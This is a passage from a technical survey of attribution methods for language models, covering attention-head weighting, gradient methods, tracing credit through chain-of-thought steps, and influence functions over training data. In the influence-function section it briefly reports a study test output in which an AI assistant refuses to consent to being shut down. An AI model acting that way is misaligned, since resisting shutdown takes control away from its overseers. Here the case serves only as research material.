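| Credit by position | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Credit traced to words | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Deleting the word | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Tracing helped when the subject was distant but hurt when the deciding word was close. It made no difference when the model had to copy a name, which again suggests that the model reads copied words at their original positions. A distant subject differs because the words after it can carry information about whether it was singular or plural.

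These scores measure agreement with a linguist's expectations, not with the effect of replacing a word. In the name task, for example, only the name to be copied counts as correct, but GPT-2 Small also relies on both occurrences of "John" to predict "Mary" rather than "John".

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention over all heads gives a useless head as much influence as a useful one. When Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances the model mentioned, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore trained a method called AT2 to give each head its own coefficient. The score for a word $s$ is

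$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the average attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the word while the model writes the sentence to be explained. To find the coefficients $\theta$, they hid random halves of the context and recorded how the probability of the model's original sentence changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes. This took 32 runs on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in all, but only once per model. After that, scoring a new text took less than half as long as running the model on it.

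AT2 did about as well as a method that repeats the hiding experiment on every new text, and it beat both average attention and the length of the gradient. This held even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was a poor guide. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. When questions came with many irrelevant passages, keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved the models' answers.

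However, AT2 still treats attention to a position as attention to the token there. It can learn to ignore a head that attends to commas, but it can't pass the comma's credit back to "hates". AT2 learns from experiments in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a token by stopping every other position from attending to it, in all layers. Removing a comma this way also removes any information it would have carried, so the training data may credit tokens that carry information as well as the tokens it came from.

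Scoring whole sentences should avoid much of this problem, because a comma and the words before it are usually in the same sentence. AT2 also worked well on sentences, even though Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on single tokens.

### Where gradient and relevance methods fail

A gradient with respect to the input already accounts for information that moves between positions, since it is computed back through every layer. Its main weakness is that it measures the response to a tiny change, while replacing a word is a large one. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, which is almost flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z=-5$ its slope is about 0.007, so the gradient predicts that raising $z$ by 10 would add 0.07. The actual increase is 5. Replacing a word can therefore change the answer completely even when the word's gradient is close to zero.

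Gradient × input has another problem. It multiplies the gradient $g$ by the word's embedding $x$, which estimates the effect of shrinking that embedding to zero. Replacing the word with one whose embedding is $x'$ would change the output by roughly $g\cdot(x-x')$, and $g\cdot x$ may be a poor estimate of that change. On Jin and colleagues' synthetic tasks, gradient × input had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with the effects of replacing words. On the name task in GPT-2 XL, it ranked the right name lower than a random ranking would.

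Integrated gradients reduce the first problem by covering the whole path from a blank input to the real one, but the result depends on which blank input is chosen and can still miss sharp changes along that path. Pramanik and colleagues tested the method by disturbing the input in proportion to each word's score and measuring the change in the output. On a task with distracting sentences between two related words, integrated gradients scored 1.87 in GPT-J and 0.13 in Llama-3.1-70B. Rollout scored lower in both, at 0.41 and −1.48.

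Their own method, HETA, scored 10.3 and 9.9. It adds the effect of masking each word to a measure of the function's curvature, which can be large where the slope is zero. It then multiplies the sum by a form of rollout that accounts for value vectors. Averaged over several tasks in GPT-J, the combination scored 9.8, while no single part scored above 3.2. That suggests rollout can be useful as a filter even if it is a bad score by itself.

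The results of a second test are harder to trust. The test takes the share of a method's scores that falls on the evidence and subtracts the share that falls on an irrelevant passage. By that definition, a method without negative scores, such as HETA, can't get a result above 1, but the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

Relevance propagation also works backwards through the whole network, starting with the output's score and dividing it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules designed to keep the total the same. In Lan and colleagues' test, a version adapted to transformers scored 0.57 at finding the answer, close to the 0.60 of their attention score. When they hid words from the model to see whether the highest-scoring ones mattered more than the lowest-scoring ones, the two methods were practically tied and far ahead of rollout. Relevance propagation cut the speed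 of text generation by 53%, compared with 23% for the attention score.

A tie on SQuAD doesn't show that the two methods would do equally well elsewhere. If the model reads the answer word directly, a score that ignores information passing through other tokens misses very little. Replacing words in the stories about who loves parties would compare the methods better, because Pythia-2.8b gets much of the sentiment in those stories from commas.

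## Attribution to prompts through written reasoning, and to words in training documents

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", then "Ann has 10 pens left." When writing the last sentence, it can copy "10" from the second step. A method that scores only direct influences on the answer would give that step most of the credit and the prompt almost none. The written steps carry information from the prompt to the answer, much as commas carry sentiment in Pythia, but users can read the information in the steps.

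In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used relevance propagation to measure how much of the credit for an answer goes to the reasoning steps. They tested correct answers from Qwen3-8B on a task that required finding several items in a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit grew from about 80% to over 90%. The method also ranked the prompt tokens less accurately when the model reasoned first. The top tenth of the ranking then contained less than 10% of the relevant tokens, compared with 26% when the model answered directly.

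### Passing credit back through the steps

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the credit back to the prompt with a method called CAGE. Its graph connects pieces of text, unlike the feature graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each generated token $t$, any existing attribution method first scores every earlier token $i$. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, which gives shares $A_{t,i}$ that add up to one. The total influence of prompt token $p$ on token $t$ is then

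$$Y_{t,p}=A_{t,p}+\sum_{i}A_{t,i}\,Y_{i,p}$$

where the sum covers the generated tokens before $t$. The first term is the direct effect, and the second passes each step's credit back to the prompt. With all the shares in one matrix, the solution is

$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

Each power of $A$ covers the routes with that many steps. To explain several output tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$.

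The table gives invented shares for the pens example, with one row for each sentence the model writes.

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| "Ann has 10 pens left." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The boxes' total influence on the second step is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64. Their total influence on the last sentence is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.652, which leaves 0.348 for the pens Ann gave away. A method that kept only the direct effects would give each prompt sentence 0.05 and discard the other 0.90.

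Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without the graph, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences to reduce computation. In one dataset, the models had to repeat three of nine Wikipedia claims. In another, MorehopQA, they had to combine facts from a long text. The third contained multi-step arithmetic problems, to which Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences.

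On the arithmetic problems, they measured coverage, the proportion of relevant prompt sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table gives some of the results.

| Attribution method | Llama 3 8B, direct only | Llama 3 8B, graph | Qwen 3 4B, direct only | Qwen 3 4B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking a sentence | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Replacing a sentence | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.196 | 0.458 |
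| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.382 | 0.414 |

The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This figure may overstate the improvement, because coverage rewards an even spread of credit, and a model may not rely equally on every relevant sentence. In a second test, Walker and Ewetz masked the prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The graph did better in all 120 comparisons, but the gains averaged only 11% to 16%, and some were negligible.

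Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because such scores can flip sign repeatedly along a chain and cancel real influence. The drawback is that a prompt sentence that counted against the answer receives no attribution.

Scoring every pair of tokens separately is slow for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of generated text $S$ at once. An attention head copies the same vector $v_j$ from position $j$ to every reader, so the method can add up the attention weights first:

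$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j=v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}$$

A first pass scores the text before the answer. A second pass then uses the scores on the reasoning as weights to move credit towards the prompt. This method was more than 130 times faster than existing ones, and even one extra pass improved the results.

The same idea works for other kinds of intermediate text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to models that reason about images, and *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to agents' conversations, where information may pass through several earlier turns. On one benchmark, tracing back through the turns raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scores, including AT2, which uses learned head weights. For a score based only on similarity of meaning, which uses nothing from inside the model, the share rose from 40%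 to 77%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from following the text, so the gain is weak evidence about how the model moves information.

### What the written steps don't show

A graph of the text can credit the wrong prompt sentence if the hidden states at a step contain information that the step's words don't express. For example, while the model writes "3 × 4 = 12", the hidden states there could already contain the fact that Ann gives away 2 pens. If the next step reads that fact from those states, an attention-based score would credit "3 × 4 = 12". The graph would then pass 90% of that credit to the sentence about the boxes, because that sentence determined the step's wording, even though the information came from the sentence about giving away pens.

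CAGE also has no edges between prompt tokens. If "hates" affects the answer through a comma in the prompt, an attention-based score would credit the comma, and the graph could not pass that credit back to "hates". Masking prompt words avoids both errors because it also changes the hidden states at later positions. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

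*MEMENTO* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether the states matter. Its models summarise each block of their reasoning, and later tokens can attend to the summary but not the block. The model computes the summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the block, so they may contain information that the summary's words leave out. Recomputing the keys and values without access to the block, while keeping the same words, lowered performance by 15 percentage points.

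This is good evidence that a model's internal states at written tokens can carry information that doesn't appear in the words. The effect may matter less elsewhere than this result suggests, because these models learned to work without the original reasoning. In an ordinary model, later tokens can still attend to the earlier steps and the prompt, so a hidden copy is less necessary.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used activation patching on 1,319 arithmetic problems. They saved the hidden states from a run in which the model reasoned step by step, then copied one state at a time to the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems,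 including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model's written reasoning had got wrong.

The 99.5% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because they tried every reasoning token at about half the layers and counted one success as enough. When they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer. A patch might also work by making the model reason, without carrying any part of the solution. Patches from verbs and names worked best, and these often led the model to write out its reasoning. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning, when the model had calculated less, also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22% in Llama).

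In Mehrafarin and colleagues' results, punctuation had the third-lowest success rate of 12 kinds of token in Llama (16%) but the fourth-highest in Qwen 2.5 7B (22%). They describe punctuation as the least useful kind, which these results don't support for both models. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), finds a separate direction for each problem by comparing the states whose patches succeeded with those whose patches failed.

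Removing a whole reasoning step doesn't separate the effect of its words from the effect of its hidden states. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each prompt sentence and reasoning step in turn, record how the probability of every later step changes, and fit a linear model to the results. Their scores predicted the effects of further removals better than scores from an earlier method that masked sentences. They deliberately do not analyze internal representations.

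### Scoring a fixed response

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-probability of the same written response under the original prompt and a masked version. The words of the reasoning stay the same, but the hidden states at those words can change, so the comparison includes influence that passes through them.

DeltaTrace then divides the difference among the prompt tokens. It works backwards through the network as a gradient method does, but replaces each local slope with the average slope between the two runs:

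$$\frac{h_1-h_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

Here $a$ is the input to one operation, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to the original and masked runs. For the earlier function $\log(1+e^z)$, the average slope between −5 and 5 is 0.5, which gives the correct change of 5, whereas using the gradient gave only 0.07. The tokens' scores add up to the measured difference, and a negative score means that the token counted against the response.

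On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace in a deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. On MorehopQA, DeltaTrace scored 0.070 and FlashTrace scored 0.128, where lower is better. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several keys at once. The test suits DeltaTrace because it measures the probability of the same fixed response that the method divides up. But DeltaTrace also found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text in all six tasks that hid facts among distractors.

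Attribution results depend heavily on which part of the response an analyst scores. In the pens example, masking the boxes would lower the probability of "3 × 4 = 12", but it might barely affect the final "10", because "12 − 2 = 10" would still be in the text. Scoring the whole response gives the boxes credit, but it combines the reasons for the answer with the reasons for everything else the model wrote. Scoring only the final "10" would measure just the influence that doesn't depend on the wording of the steps. Comparing the two scores could help show how much influence travels through hidden states and how much through written words.

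Even a correct graph might not show what the model used a step for. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation and that their meaning in English can be a poor guide to it.

### Tracing an output to training documents

Attribution can also trace an output to training documents. Influence functions estimate how a model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if its developers added a document to the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One test output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters,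 the top passages mostly just shared words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing".

Let $q$ be the gradient of the loss on the output and $r$ the gradient of the loss on the training document, both with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix $G$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because $r$ is a sum over the document's positions, Grosse and colleagues can split the influence by token:

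$$\text{influence}\approx q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r=\sum_t q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r_t$$

They display the terms of this sum as a heatmap over the document. But each $r_t$ belongs to a position and doesn't depend only on the token there. For one weight matrix in the network,

$$r_t=\delta_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. Attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into $a_t$. In the other direction, later positions read from position $t$, so $\delta_t$ includes the errors in predicting later tokens.

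In a training sentence such as "John hates parties, so he stayed home," $a_t$ at the comma may contain the dislike expressed by "hates", and $\delta_t$ may contain the error in predicting "home". A large score at the comma could therefore reflect a connection between "hates" and "home". A heatmap of the training sentence mixes in information from tokens on both sides, whereas a prompt heatmap at a middle layer of a decoder mixes in information only from earlier tokens.

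Grosse and colleagues warn that if a model gathers information at tokens such as punctuation marks, removing the highlighted token may not have the largest effect. They argue this but did not measure it. Tigges and colleagues' experiments support the premise that models gather information at such tokens, for sentiment in Pythia, but they didn't study training. None of the later papers on influence methods discussed here compared removing a highlighted punctuation mark with removing the words before it.

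### The one-token offset and erasing tokens

Even if no information gathers at particular positions, the heatmap highlights one token too early, because a decoder predicts each token from the position before it. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the heatmap highlights "President". Grosse and colleagues also found that they could learn little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative.

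Their alternative estimates how the trained parameters would change if someone erased a single token. Each token has two roles in training, so there are two versions:

- To erase a token as an output, they remove its prediction from the loss but leave the token in the text for later predictions.
- To erase it as an input, they set its embedding to zero.

Output erasure is fairly natural and also corrects the offset, because each score belongs to the token that the model predicts. It is also cheap to compute. They move the parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that makes the test output more likely, which gives $\theta'$, and compare the log-probability of every token $y_t$ in the training document:

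$$\frac{\log p_{\theta'}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. One run with each set of parameters scores every token.

Input erasure is harder to define, and Grosse and colleagues say they found no satisfying way to do it. A zero embedding isn't the same as a missing word, and their calculation, like other gradients, measures only the effect of a tiny change in the embedding's size.

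The versions gave different results for the output "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential training document, the original heatmap highlighted "of", while input erasure gave the highest score to "water" and output erasure to "hydrogen". The one-token offset could explain the first result, because "of" comes immediately before "hydrogen" in the document, so the example doesn't clearly support the warning about gathered information. Grosse and colleagues show only two such comparisons. They recommend the original heatmap mainly for finding influential sentences or paragraphs, where a shift from a word to a nearby comma usually matters little.

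### Newer token scores

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use a score similar to output erasure. They train two copies of a model for ten steps on the generated text, making the text more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. A training token's score is the difference in its log-probability between the two copies. Like output erasure, this shows which predictions are connected to the output, but not which earlier words made those predictions possible. When they retrained small models without the top-ranked training passages, the loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three other methods. This supports the ranking of passages but doesn't test the scores of individual tokens.

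*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) scores each training token's influence on each output token separately, whereas Grosse and colleagues score its influence on the whole output. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also splits influence by token, but to score a sentence, it removes the sentence from the document and recalculates the influence. This is closer to what most users want to know, because removing the sentence also changes the states in the rest of the document.

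Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested token scores on documents whose role they knew. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that only certain documents could have taught it each answer. The usual loss often highlighted the wrong words. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative based on log-odds are related by

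$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

At $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the alternative. A model that has learned a fact well may predict the fact's key word confidently, so that word can get a score near zero.

In one document about a rule for sorting objects, the usual loss gave the highest scores to irrelevant object names and ranked the document 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds, the words that stated the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. Using log-odds and averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where retraining without the documents that one method ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% with the usual loss.

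These results show that a training heatmap can mislead for a reason unrelated to information moving between positions. They don't test Grosse and colleagues' warning, which Yu and colleagues repeat for their own scores. Invented facts would make a direct test practical. Researchers could find documents in which a punctuation mark gets a high score, then retrain the model once with that mark replaced and once with the key word before it replaced. If replacing the word reduced what the model learned far more than replacing the mark did, the heatmap would have highlighted the wrong token.
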